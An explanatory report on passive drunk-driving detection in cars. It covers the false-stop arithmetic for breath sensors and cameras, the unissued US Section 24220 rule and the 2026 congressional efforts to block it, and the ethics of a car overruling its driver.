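The average US driver makes about 890 trips a year (227 billion ÷ 255 million). A system with 99.9 percent specificity would wrongly stop that driver 0.89 times a year, or roughly once every 13 months. If the errors fell at random, about 59 percent of drivers would have at least one false stop in a given year.

The next table shows how these figures change with specificity, keeping sensitivity at 99.9 percent and using the CDC's base rate.

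| Specificity | False stops a year, nationwide | Average time between false stops for one driver | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 6 weeks | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 13 months | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 11 years | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 112 years | 98% |
| 99.9999% | 227,000 | 1,100 years | 99.8% |

A system that is 99.99 percent accurate would wrongly stop a driver about five times in a lifetime. If it made only one error in a million trips, most people would never have a false stop, but it would still stop more than 600 sober drivers a day.

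Engineers would need about three million sober trips without a single false alarm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a sensor's false-alarm rate is below one in a million. More generally, if a sensor raises no false alarms in *n* sober trips, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3 ÷ *n* at that confidence level.

### Where a breath sensor's errors fall

Most of an alcohol sensor's random errors affect drivers close to the legal limit, as the DADSS modelling indicated. The risk of a false positive therefore varies between sober trips, although the national sum treats it as the same for all of them. NHTSA considers the error rate of current technology near the limit unacceptably high.

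Suppose a sensor's readings scatter around the true BAC in a bell curve with a standard error of 0.005. Good breath testers can achieve this, though it is much less precise than the DADSS specification of 0.0003. If the car acts at 0.08, a driver at 0.07 is two standard errors below the limit, and the sensor will read 0.08 or higher about 2.3 percent of the time.

| True BAC | Distance from the limit, in standard errors | Share the sensor flags |
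|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 16 below | Practically none |
| 0.05 | 6 below | 1 in a billion |
| 0.06 | 4 below | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.07 | 2 below | 2.3% |
| 0.075 | 1 below | 16% |
| 0.085 | 1 above | 84% |
| 0.09 | 2 above | 97.7% |

If Americans made 100 million trips a year at a BAC of 0.07, this sensor would wrongly flag 2.3 million of them. The hundreds of billions of trips by drivers who had drunk nothing would add almost no false alarms. The total would be about a hundredth of the 227 million in the simple calculation.

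Mistakenly stopping drivers who are near the legal limit is also easier to defend. A driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.07 is under the limit in most states, but IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* notes that the probability of a fatal crash rises significantly at concentrations above 0.05. Keeping such a driver from starting the car may annoy them, but it could prevent a crash.

People who have not been drinking would be stopped because of errors that don't follow a bell curve. Hand sanitiser, a drunk passenger or a faulty part can produce a high reading when the driver's true BAC is zero. If this happened on one trip in 100,000, it would cause about 2.3 million false stops a year, as many as among the drivers at 0.07 in the example. A more precise sensor would not prevent them. Testing sober people in ordinary cars, with the substances and passengers they normally carry, is therefore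 at least as important as making sensors more precise.

### When a camera misjudges the same person repeatedly

A camera's errors are more likely to fall on the same drivers again and again.

Suppose a camera system makes 227 million errors a year, all of them affecting the same 1 percent of drivers. Those 2.55 million people would each have about 89 false stops a year, or roughly one in every ten trips. The national specificity would still be 99.9 percent, and most owners would report that the system worked perfectly.

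There is some evidence of this kind of clustering. The driver monitor tested by Qiu and colleagues performed worst with particular people in particular situations, including one participant in a scenario meant to cause anger and another in one meant to cause fear. It detects high demands on the driver rather than alcohol, but software that looks for signs of alcohol in drivers' faces could have the same weakness.

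Tiredness is another likely cause. In its 2024 rulemaking notice, NHTSA describes University of Iowa research in which an alcohol detection algorithm occasionally classified sober but drowsy drivers as drunk. A nurse who drives home after every night shift could trigger that error several times a week. NHTSA also asks how designers can avoid unfairly burdening older people and people with disabilities or chronic illnesses.

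An average error rate can't reveal these problems. A regulator could instead limit the share of drivers who have more than, say, two false stops a year. Carmakers would then need to follow the same people over many trips, which the short experiments on camera systems did not do.

### Checking again and again during a trip

A camera that keeps checking the driver has many chances to make a mistake, as the calculation for the Swiss track system showed. If each check wrongly flags a sober driver with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is:

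1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The average US trip lasts 24.6 minutes, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. With one check a minute and an error rate of 0.1 percent per check:

1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5 percent of trips

The average driver would have about 22 false alarms a year instead of one. Keeping false alarms to one trip in 1,000 would require each check to be wrong only about once in 25,000 times. Trips that start between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. last longer, averaging 30.8 minutes, so the problem is slightly worse when drunk driving is most common.

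If all 25 checks always gave the same answer, they would cause no more false alarms than one check. The true false alarm rate for a camera is between 0.1 and 2.5 percent of trips, and measuring it requires recordings of complete trips.

Repeated checks would also increase false alarms from breath sensors. NHTSA is considering whether cars should keep measuring alcohol during a trip, because people sometimes drink while driving. The sensor in the table above would wrongly flag a driver with a BAC of 0.075, which is below the limit, on 16 percent of checks. If the driver's BAC stayed at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm in five independent checks would be 58 percent.

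### Setting the threshold from sober rides

Capuccini and Pai (2026), in *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*, describe a method developed for rental e-scooters. It is meant to limit the share of sober rides that trigger any alarm, however many times the software checks the rider. Capuccini works for Voi, an e-scooter rental company.

The scooter records its acceleration, its rotation and the position of the throttle. Once a second, the software calculates how irregular each signal has been over the last ten seconds. It subtracts the rider's own average from other rides, and a logistic regression turns the result into an impairment score. The software raises an alarm if the running average of these scores goes above a threshold.

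Capuccini and Pai set the threshold using sober rides that the software was not trained on. For each ride, they record only the highest value that the running average reached. A ride triggers an alarm if, and only if, this peak is above the threshold. This reduces hundreds of checks to one number per ride, so the checks can't add up to more false alarms than planned.

Suppose there are *K* sober calibration rides, and the threshold is the highest of their peaks. A new sober rider sets off. If the new ride comes from the same population as the others, its peak is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *K* + 1 rides. It sets off a false alarm only if it comes first:

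Probability of a false alarm = 1 ÷ (*K* + 1)

This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But the same data can't give a smaller bound, because there is no higher sober peak to use as a threshold. Capuccini and Pai had at least 43 calibration rides for each test, so their tightest bound was 1 ÷ 44, or about 0.023.

They tested the detector on 141 rides by 25 people: 45 sober, 50 at a target BAC of 0.05 and 46 at 0.08. The participants rode a scooter limited to 7 km/h around an indoor track with a slalom, a braking zone and a figure of eight. The table gives the results at the bound of 0.023.

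| Rides | Share with an alarm | 95% confidence interval | Median time to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 2% | 0–7% | – |
| BAC 0.05 | 50% | 36–64% | 27 s |
| BAC 0.08 | 91% | 82–98% | 25 s |

Checking a driver repeatedly can push false alarms well above the intended rate. Capuccini and Pai also tried a simpler method that judged each ten-second stretch separately, with a cut-off meant to hold false alarms to the same 2.3 percent. It raised a false alarm on 11 percent of sober rides. When they aimed for 20 percent, it raised one on 80 percent.

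The detection rates are impressive for such a short ride, but they may not hold in traffic. Everyone rode sober first, then at 0.05 and 0.08, so practice or tiredness may have affected the scores. The personal averages came mostly from drunk rides, while a real customer's past rides would be mostly sober. Capuccini and Pai acknowledge that hills, traffic and different road surfaces could raise sober peaks or hide impairment.

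A bound of 0.023 is also far too loose for stopping cars, because it would allow about 20 false alarms a year for the average US driver. To lower the bound to one in a million, *K* + 1 must be a million, so the carmaker would need 999,999 sober trips. That is feasible, since about 1,100 average drivers make a million trips in a year. But a carmaker should use many more drivers than that, because one person's trips resemble each other.

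It would be harder to ensure that all the trips were sober. At the CDC's base rate, a random million trips would include about 560 drunk ones. Capuccini and Pai suggest using periods when few people are drunk, such as weekday mornings, and point out that a few drunk trips would only raise the threshold and reduce detection. But at a bound of one in a million, the threshold is the highest peak from any calibration trip, so a single very drunk driver could set it so high that the system missed nearly every other drunk driver.

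The guarantee applies to sober drivers who resemble those in the calibration data, and a tired driver on a dark road at 2 a.m. may not resemble them. It also limits only the average error rate over all trips, so the system could stay within that limit and still misjudge the same person every week.

### Trading false stops for missed drunk drivers

Qiu and colleagues made their system treat a missed high-demand case as a worse error than a false flag. In one set of results, missed cases fell from 658 to 273 out of 3,788, partly because the system left some of them unclassified. False flags rose from 3 to 131 out of 466 low-demand cases.

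This trade-off may be worthwhile when most cases are high-demand, as they were in that data, but it would be a very bad one on the road. If the same changes in error rates applied to alcohol detection, and about one trip in 1,800 involved a drunk driver, the system would wrongly flag about 7,700 more sober drivers for each extra drunk driver it detected.

If the threshold were raised from 0.08 to 0.09, the sensor with a standard error of 0.005 would wrongly flag a driver at 0.07 once in 32,000 tests instead of once in 44. But the sensor would detect 16 percent of drivers at 0.085, down from 84 percent. It would still detect nearly 98 percent of those at 0.10.

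NHTSA has suggested going much further, with a first phase that targets drivers at 0.15 or above. Even a crude sensor, with a standard error of 0.02, would wrongly flag only one in 32,000 drivers at 0.07 if it were set at 0.15, compared with 31 percent if it were set at 0.08. But it would miss most drivers between 0.08 and 0.15. Even a perfect system with this threshold could stop only the 56 percent of drinking drivers in fatal crashes who are at 0.15 or above. NHTSA also worries that people may assume they are fit to drive because the car starts, and someone at 0.14 could make that mistake.

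The car could restrict the driver only if two tests, or two sensors, both indicate alcohol. The table applies each design to every US trip, starting from a sensor with 99.9 percent specificity and a more realistic sensitivity of 90 percent.

| Design | Sober trips stopped | Drunk trips missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 227 million | 13 million |
| Two tests with independent errors | 0.2 million | 24 million |
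| Two tests, but a tenth of false positives have a lasting cause | 23 million | 24 million |
| The sensor and the Swiss track camera must agree | 36 million | 54 million |
| Two equally good sensors, and either can stop the car | 454 million | 1 million |

A second test eliminates almost all random false positives, but not those whose cause is still present when the driver tries again. Even if only a tenth of false positives have a lasting cause, that tenth makes up nearly all of the false positives that remain after the second test. For example, a 15-minute wait lets mouth alcohol clear, but a drunk passenger or a faulty sensor can still cause a sober driver to fail. Each retest also gives a drunk driver another chance to pass. If the car allowed three attempts and started after any pass, a sensor with 90 percent sensitivity would block only 73 percent of drunk drivers.

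A car is less likely to stop a sober driver by mistake if two different sensors must agree. NHTSA describes a design in which a breath sensor set at about 0.02 activates a camera check, and the car acts only if the driver's behaviour also suggests impairment. Hand sanitiser might set off the breath sensor, but it would not affect the driver's eyes. However, the second sensor must also be good at detecting drunk drivers. Adding the Swiss track camera, which misses more than a third of drivers above 0.05, would remove five-sixths of the false stops but make the system miss four times as many drunk drivers.

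The two sensors can also be wrong at the same time. A designated driver taking drunk friends home at 2 a.m. may have both alcohol in the air around them and tired eyes. Multiplying the two error rates would greatly underestimate that driver's risk of a false stop.

The car could warn the driver or limit its speed instead of refusing to move. Capuccini and Pai recommend this for their own detector, because an alarm shows only that someone is riding unusually, not that they are drunk. The system would make just as many errors, but each would do less harm. However, the drunk drivers it detected would stay on the road. If limiting speed prevented half as many deaths as refusing to start, a system that detected 90 percent of drunk drivers would save no more lives than one that stopped 45 percent of them from driving.

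How mild the response should be depends on how dangerous a false stop is. At best, a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would prevent nearly all of the 11,904 deaths a year in crashes involving drunk drivers:

False stops per death prevented = 227 million ÷ 11,904 ≈ 19,000

If more than one false stop in 19,000 led to a death, the system would kill more people than it saved. Bradbury warns of cars that stop working in heavy traffic or leave people stranded at night in remote places, and argues that NHTSA would have to count the resulting deaths against the benefits. False stops might cause deaths at that rate if cars stopped in motorway lanes, but are very unlikely to if the system only keeps a parked car from starting until the driver passes a second test ten minutes later.

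## The US law requiring impaired-driving technology in new cars

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in November 2021, orders NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that stops or restricts impaired drivers. Supporters call the section the HALT Drunk Driving Act, a name that honours the Abbas family, whom a drunk driver killed in 2019. As of 2026 NHTSA has not issued the requirement, and some members of Congress have spent much of the year trying to cancel it.

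### Two ways to comply

Section 24220 lets carmakers choose between two methods or combine them. A car can passively monitor how someone drives to "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired", or it can passively and accurately detect whether the driver's BAC is at or above the federal benchmark of 0.08. In every case, the car must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment or a BAC at or above that benchmark.

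A warning is therefore not enough, although it satisfies the European rules on drowsiness and distraction. Euro NCAP's usual response, in which the car brakes slightly earlier, probably wouldn't be enough either, because the driver can still drive anywhere at any speed.

The BAC benchmark is the same nationwide. In Utah, where the legal limit is 0.05, a car could comply with the federal law and still let someone with a BAC of 0.06 drive, even though the police could arrest them for it.

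The monitoring method is broader because its wording refers to impairment without specifying alcohol. NHTSA concluded from this that Congress did not mean to limit the rule to drunkenness, so its January 2024 notice also covers drowsiness and distraction. The notice leaves out drugs other than alcohol because the sensors and tests for them are not mature enough.

The Secretary of Transportation, who oversees NHTSA, had to issue a final rule by 15 November 2024. The Secretary can extend the deadline by up to three years if a standard can't yet meet the general legal requirements for vehicle safety rules. A full extension would move the deadline to 15 November 2027, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. Once the rule is final, carmakers get two to three years to comply.

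Until then, NHTSA has to report to Congress at least once a year on why there is no rule, what the technology can do and when it expects to finish. It submitted the first report on 13 December 2024, four weeks late, and the next in February 2026, about 14 months later. Carmakers don't have to install anything until a final rule takes effect, even though NHTSA has missed the deadline for issuing one.

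### The "kill switch" claim

Opponents often call the technology a "kill switch". Some use the term to mean that the government could turn off people's cars remotely. Keith Self, a Republican representative from Texas, claimed that the government would be able to "shut off your car whenever it wants", according to Kelley Blue Book's *Explaining the car kill switch con*.

The Oakland Post's *Debate grows over kill switch mandate* reports that the Associated Press, PolitiFact and USA Today all found that Section 24220 does not authorise remote access to vehicles or let the police shut them down. MADD (2026) adds that it does not authorise GPS tracking or the collection of driver data.

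The law doesn't forbid those things either. The EU regulation expressly bars third parties from receiving data from the monitoring systems it requires, but Section 24220 leaves any such protection to NHTSA.

Other critics use "kill switch" to mean that a car could disable itself. The term is loaded but accurate in this sense, because the law is intended to keep a car from starting for a drunk driver. Kelley Blue Book accepts that the law arguably creates this kind of kill switch.

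Consumer Reports points out that no car of the 2027 model year will have to detect drunkenness, although social media posts have also warned people to buy a car before the technology becomes compulsory in 2027. The warnings may stem from confusion between the latest possible deadline for writing the rule and the date when cars must comply.

### Words without definitions

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* says the law gives few details and predicts that the implementing rule will supply many of those missing. The law does not define several of its most important words.

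| Word in the law | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "passively" | Whether the car may ask for a deliberate breath after an unclear reading |
| "accurately" | How many sober drivers a system may restrict, and how many drunk drivers it may miss |
| "impaired" | Which conditions count, and how severe they must be |
| "limit" | How far the car must restrict the driver, and for how long |

NHTSA interprets "passively" to mean without any direct action by the occupants, so the DADSS puff sensor that companies can already license does not qualify. It also found no clear and consistent definition of "impaired" among engineers or in the industry.

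The word "limit" matters most to the driver. It could mean that the car won't start, or that it enters a "limp mode" that restricts its speed, as CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* notes. NHTSA has not proposed either. The law's definition of the technology also doesn't mention a second test for a driver who disputes the result, or an exception for someone fleeing a wildfire.

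Congress often leaves technical details to a regulator, which can change them more easily as technology improves. But the details missing from this law determine whether the rule would be a mild restriction on very drunk drivers or a daily risk for sober ones. Supporters and opponents can each imagine a different system, and it's impossible to tell from the text which side is right.

### A test that every carmaker can predict

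NHTSA can't copy Section 24220 word for word into a regulation. Under the Safety Act, the 1966 law that governs US vehicle standards, a standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be written in objective terms. When a carmaker certifies a car, it must be able to know with certainty whether the car would pass NHTSA's test.

This rules out much of what researchers have done so far. In the McLean Hospital trial and the Swiss track study, the results depended partly on which volunteers took part, so a carmaker could pass such a test with one group of drinkers and fail it with another. The European drowsiness test, in which at least ten people rate their own sleepiness, would have the same problem.

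NHTSA has developed a prototype machine to replace volunteers in tests of breath sensors. It simulates an exhalation from an alcohol-impaired person. Testers could put it where the driver's head would be, set a known alcohol level and repeat the same breath as often as needed. They could also change one condition at a time, such as the distance to the sensor or the fan setting. The agency is exploring a similar device for touch sensors.

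The machine solves the legal problem better than the scientific one. It can show that a sensor measures a standard breath correctly, but a car that passed every test could still overestimate the BAC of a driver with an unusually high ratio of breath alcohol to blood alcohol. NHTSA would probably also need evidence from real people, even if only the machine test determined whether a car passed.

The agency also faces a circular problem. After validating the machine, it needs to study how the rest of the car affects the readings, but no production car has a passive breath or touch sensor. Carmakers have little reason to install one before they know what the rule will require.

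Camera systems are even harder to test. To test an alcohol sensor, a machine can release the same amount of alcohol every time, but a camera system looks for changes in gaze, blinking and steering that vary from one drunk person to another. NHTSA says it would need additional tools and protocols for these systems, and it is still evaluating how a test could satisfy the Safety Act.

### What NHTSA has concluded so far

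In its January 2024 notice, NHTSA asked the public to comment on three options: detecting BAC, detecting impairment through driver monitoring, or combining them. It also asked how a system could distinguish alcohol impairment from drowsiness, and whether it needs to.

NHTSA received more than 3,000 unique comments. Two years later, it told Congress in its February 2026 report that its findings had not changed materially since December 2024. It knew of no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and of none that came close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

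The agency said it was committed to issuing the standard and expects the technology, once mature, to have a "dramatic impact" on road safety. It is also working on dashboard symbols to alert drivers that they appear to be impaired.

Section 24220 requires each report to include an anticipated timeline, but the section with that title in the February report contains no dates. It lists the issues NHTSA still has to resolve, including test procedures, cybersecurity and consumer acceptance. As Fix (2026) points out in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule as of October 2026. After a proposal, it would still have to take public comments, analyse them and write the final rule, so a final rule by November 2027 looks very unlikely.

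### Ten thousand lives a year

Supporters of the law rely heavily on an IIHS estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. IIHS starts with deaths in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or above, then estimates how many would not have happened if every driver had been below that level. It leaves out crashes that would probably have happened anyway, such as when a sober driver hits a drunk driver's car.

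NHTSA's figures for 2024 lead to a similar result. If alcohol was a causal factor in 94 percent of these deaths:

Deaths that alcohol helped to cause = 11,904 × 0.94 ≈ 11,200

The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate measures the size of the problem, not how well any device works. Saving that many people would require every car on the road to have the system, the system to detect nearly every driver over the limit, and no driver to bypass it. The estimate also assumes that the car's response always prevents a death, but an impaired driver could still kill someone in a car that only limited its speed.

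MADD usually qualifies the estimate of lives saved with the words "when fully implemented", which allows for the time the technology will take to spread but not for its errors. The head of the DADSS coalition has projected a more believable reduction of about 70 percent, which would still prevent about 8,300 deaths a year at the 2024 level.

### Is the technology ready?

MADD's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* says that anti-drunk-driving technology "already exists today". It cites Seeing Machines' September 2025 announcement that its driver monitoring system could detect alcohol impairment, and Smart Eye's announcement that two Japanese car models will have its version of the feature in 2028. According to MADD, adding the function to an existing camera could cost less than $10 per car, while a DADSS breath sensor could cost $150 to $200 at first.

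MADD can point to products and prototypes that respond to alcohol, but NHTSA is asking whether any of them is accurate enough to restrict every driver in the country. The evidence supports NHTSA on accuracy, because the suppliers' announcements do not show how often their systems misjudge sober drivers as impaired, and the passive DADSS sensor is not yet ready to license.

Carmakers have been cautious. Industry experts told NHTSA that most of the technologies were in early development and that none had shown enough reliability to support a regulation, particularly one that restricts driving. But the industry also helps to fund DADSS, and Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, said in 2023 that the technology was coming and would be "good for everyone". These positions are compatible, because a carmaker may want to sell a feature once it works without being legally required to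 install it by a fixed date.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged NHTSA in 2024 to use its power to delay the rule and send Congress the periodic reports instead, which is roughly what NHTSA has done. *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that simpler measures against drunk driving would be more cost-effective.

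The price of the hardware is a weak objection if the system works. NHTSA values each death prevented at about $14.1 million. Suppose that a sensor adds $200 to each of 16 million new vehicles sold in a year:

Total cost = 16 million × $200 = $3.2 billion

Deaths needed to justify it = $3.2 billion ÷ $14.1 million ≈ 227

Those vehicles would have to prevent 227 deaths over their lifetimes, a small fraction of the number that either IIHS or DADSS expects. The calculation leaves out repairs and false stops, which could cost much more than the sensor. Other measures might save more lives for the same money, as the Reason Foundation argues, but that is a reason to adopt them as well, unless they compete for the same budget.

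Many opponents in Congress object to the mandate itself. The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* reports that Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, argues the government has no right to require technology that shuts down a car, "not to mention without due process". Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) quotes a warning that the dashboard would become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". Representative John James would let buyers choose the feature but never require it. A more accurate sensor would make wrongful stops much rarer, but it would not answer these objections.

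### Votes and amendments in 2026

On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off money for the rule. The vote was 164 to 268, according to Hoodline's *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan* (2026). Fox News' *'YOU'RE HOSED'*, a column hostile to the law, complains that 57 Republicans voted against the amendment.

Opponents then tried to repeal Section 24220 by attaching a sentence to other bills. On 27 April, Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, proposed adding the repeal to the end of a bill (Roy, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*). Fox News connects his effort to legislation on foreign surveillance. On 18 May, Burlison (2026), a Missouri Republican, offered a nearly identical sentence in the House transport committee. The committee agreed on its new highway bill four days later, according to ITS America's *Surface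 Transportation Reauthorization* (2026). Neither proposal has become law.

Perry has a separate bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, which he introduced in February 2025. It was still in committee in April 2026. He was promoting it again in July on privacy and cost grounds, as reported by McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

Opponents had their main success on 3 June, when the House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, voted 33 to 26 for an amendment to block implementation of Section 24220 in the 2027 financial year. It then approved the whole transport and housing bill by 34 to 27. The committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026) lists the amendment under Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican. His co-sponsors were Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican,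 and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat from Washington State.

The amendment keeps money for research and provides that the Secretary of Transportation "may study" technology to prevent drunk driving. MADD objected that it turned a requirement into "the possibility of a study". Unlike a repeal, a ban on spending leaves the law in place. Section 24220 would still require NHTSA to write a rule, but the agency would have no money to do it. Such a ban normally lasts only for the year that the bill covers, so opponents of the rule would have to get it renewed every year or it would lapse.

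Congress has not enacted that bill. Instead it passed a stopgap law, which the Senate approved by 90 to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September. The law extends government funding and the existing highway programmes until 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). The debate over the new highway bill has therefore moved to the weeks after the November elections, as Devitt (2026) expected in *Senate spending patch would delay controversial OMB grant funding rule*.

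The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft of the transport and housing bill on 16 November. The House and Senate must agree on a single text before the June amendment can take effect. Lawmakers returned from their Thanksgiving break on 30 November with less than two weeks to extend funding again or face a government shutdown, according to Johnson (2026), in *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess*.

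In early December 2026, Section 24220 is still in force. NHTSA has missed the original deadline and has proposed no rule, but it may still work on one. Another stopgap would probably keep things this way for a few more weeks or months. A full-year spending bill or a new highway bill could change that, and either would give opponents another chance to add a ban or a repeal.

### Ten thousand cars per carmaker

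In December 2025, Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to require alcohol detection in some new cars without waiting for NHTSA's rule. According to a summary on congress.wiki, each carmaker that sells more than 250,000 vehicles a year would have to sell at least 10,000 cars a year with alcohol detection. The cars would have to meet the DADSS performance specification and Euro NCAP's alcohol requirements. The obligation would end when NHTSA's rule took effect.

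The bill would solve the circular problem by putting equipped cars on the road. If a dozen carmakers qualified, they would sell 120,000 of these cars in the first year. At the US average of about 890 trips a year per driver, the cars would make around 107 million trips a year, enough to detect very rare false alarms. Researchers could measure how the systems performed with hand sanitiser, drunk passengers and tired nurses, and fewer than 1 percent of new-car buyers would bear the risk.

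The timetable is the bill's main weakness. Carmakers would have 180 days to comply, but NHTSA estimated that fitting and testing a finished DADSS sensor would take 18 to 24 months. The specification is also a problem because it allows an error of only 0.0003 at the legal limit, and no published test shows a sensor achieving that accuracy in people. A revised bill with a longer deadline and a looser standard would be more useful.

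A cash prize for developers is another option. The government would pay only if somebody succeeded, and NHTSA would not have to commit to a particular kind of sensor. But the organisers would need an agreed test to identify the winner, and NHTSA lacks one. A prize might be most valuable if it rewarded independent evidence of low false-alarm rates rather than another prototype.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), a draft vehicle safety bill, takes a milder approach. It would require NHTSA to publish a plan every two years covering the rules that Congress has ordered. For each overdue rule, the agency would have to explain the delay, give expected dates for the next steps, and state whether outside experts had developed test criteria it could use. This would at least make it harder for the agency to submit a timeline without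 dates.

### Safety ratings instead of a mandate

Consumer ratings could reward carmakers for fitting this technology before any rule exists. NHTSA is considering whether to include impaired-driving technology in its New Car Assessment Program, which gives buyers safety information about new cars. IIHS plans to add features that address risky behaviour, including impaired driving, to the criteria for its Top Safety Pick+ award by 2030. Carmakers advertise this award, so many would probably try to keep it.

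Safety ratings are a sensible way to begin with a technology whose error rates are still uncertain. A rating organisation can start with a modest requirement and tighten it every few years. It can also give credit for mild responses that would not satisfy Section 24220. A carmaker that doubts its sensor can forgo the points, whereas under a federal standard it could not sell the car.

But ratings work less well for drunk driving than for crash protection. Nearly everyone wants a car that protects them in a crash, but people who regularly drive drunk have a reason to avoid one that might stop them from driving. Parents and company fleets may choose the feature for other drivers, which would help. To reach the drivers who cause most of the harm, carmakers would have to make it standard in popular models and difficult to turn off.

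### The wait for older cars to disappear

Even a compulsory system would take many years to have its full effect, because it would apply only to new cars. In the AAA Foundation's survey, cars of the newest model year account for about 7 percent of US trips, and cars up to four years old for 34 percent. The table is based on the assumptions that drunk-driving deaths are spread across cars in the same proportions as trips, and that their annual number would otherwise stay the same.

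| Cars with the system | Deaths prevented a year, IIHS estimate | Deaths prevented a year, DADSS projection |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model year only | 700 | 580 |
| Five newest model years | 3,400 | 2,800 |
| Every car | 10,000 | 8,300 |

If NHTSA issued a final rule in November 2027 and gave carmakers the full three years, the system would become compulsory in late 2030. The second row of the table would then correspond to about 2035. If each model year accounts for 7 percent of trips, covering the whole fleet would take at least 14 years, and in practice longer, because some people keep cars for decades.

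The early benefits could be smaller than the table shows if drunk drivers tend to own older cars. Some might also keep an old car longer, or buy a used one, to avoid the system. But some of the benefits would come sooner if carmakers installed the system before the deadline.

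## When a car may overrule its driver

More accurate sensors would make wrongful stops rarer, but they would not settle whether a car should be able to overrule its driver. Some objections apply even to a perfect sensor, such as the complaint that it treats every driver as a suspect. Others, including most about fairness and liability, arise only because sensors make mistakes.

### Harm to other people

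Drunk drivers endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist (2012), in *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, consider how far this justifies a Swedish plan, later dropped, to put interlocks in all new cars. Paternalism means limiting people's liberty for their own good, so requiring interlocks is paternalistic if the aim is to protect drunk drivers from themselves, but not if it is to protect other road users. The aim of sparing society the cost of treating injured drunk drivers is harder to classify, because a society could in principle refuse to pay. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist conclude that its classification depends on whether we take a welfare state for granted.

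The distinction matters because 61 percent of the 11,904 people who died in US drunk-driving crashes in 2024 were the impaired drivers themselves. A strict opponent of paternalism could leave them out of the calculation, along with passengers who chose to get in. That leaves 3,174 people outside the drunk driver's vehicle. If every car had a system that prevented 70 percent of these deaths, as the head of the DADSS coalition projects for drunk-driving deaths in general:

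Deaths prevented = 3,174 × 0.70 ≈ 2,200 a year

This is still about ten times the 227 deaths that would have to be prevented to justify putting a $200 sensor in each year's new cars. Paying for the hardware can therefore be justified without paternalism, although the calculation leaves out false stops.

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist also defend some paternalism. Alcohol impairs the decision to drive as well as the driving, so a car that stops a very drunk person may not be overruling a fully voluntary choice. Philosophers call interfering with such less-than-voluntary choices soft paternalism. The paper cites estimates that about half of the drivers who die after drinking are alcoholics, whose drinking may not be fully voluntary either. A measure that is justified because it protects pedestrians also remains justified if it protects the driver too.

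The philosopher Douglas Husak argued in 1994 that drunk driving is not a serious offence. As Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist summarise the argument, a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10 is three to seven times as likely to cause a crash as a typical sober driver. But the chance of dying on a five-mile drive is about one in ten million, so even ten times that risk is tiny. Sleepiness, stress and putting on make-up at the wheel also make driving more dangerous, yet the law does not punish them as such.

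Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist reply that a large increase in a small risk of death may well be unacceptable. They accept the comparison with other dangerous driving, but take it as a reason to prefer prevention to harsh punishment. A driver whose car won't start only misses a trip, whereas a Swedish driver above 0.10 faced at least a month in prison when they wrote, though courts often suspended the sentence or replaced it with community service.

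Husak's comparison is also awkward for supporters of alcohol detection, because if danger to others justifies overruling a drunk driver, it should also justify overruling a sober one who is doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A compulsory speed limiter is in one respect easier to defend, since it blocks only illegal driving if it has the right limit, while an alcohol system also blocks lawful trips whenever it wrongly flags a sober driver. The harm-to-others argument supports an alcohol system only if those errors are rare or easy to correct.

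### Testing everyone without suspicion

A sensor in every car would test about 255 million US drivers, most of whom never drive drunk. Supporters can point to roadside checks, described by the German vehicle-testing company DEKRA, in which police already test all drivers, whether or not their driving looked suspicious.

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist argue that a police stop is more intrusive than blowing into an alcohol interlock in one's own car. Random checks intrude less overall only because they are rare, which also makes them less effective. Anyone who would accept enough police checks to prevent most drunk driving should therefore accept an interlock.

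The comparison fails once the result is positive. NHTSA points out in its 2024 notice that police officers don't usually rely on an alcohol reading alone. They also consider how the person drove, looks and speaks, and may ask for a field sobriety test. A sober driver can explain the situation to an officer but not to a car, which acts on its sensors. However, an officer can arrest the driver, whereas the car can only keep them from driving it.

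Seat belts are another common comparison, since everyone has to wear one even though very few people will crash on a given day. But wearing a belt doesn't involve being assessed, as taking an alcohol test does. Belts also mainly protect the wearer, so requiring them is more paternalistic than requiring an alcohol test.

Red lights, which Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist mention, are a closer match. Careful drivers could often cross safely on red, but everyone has to wait because the rule must suit the general population. But a false alcohol reading singles out one driver and may delay them for much longer than a red light would.

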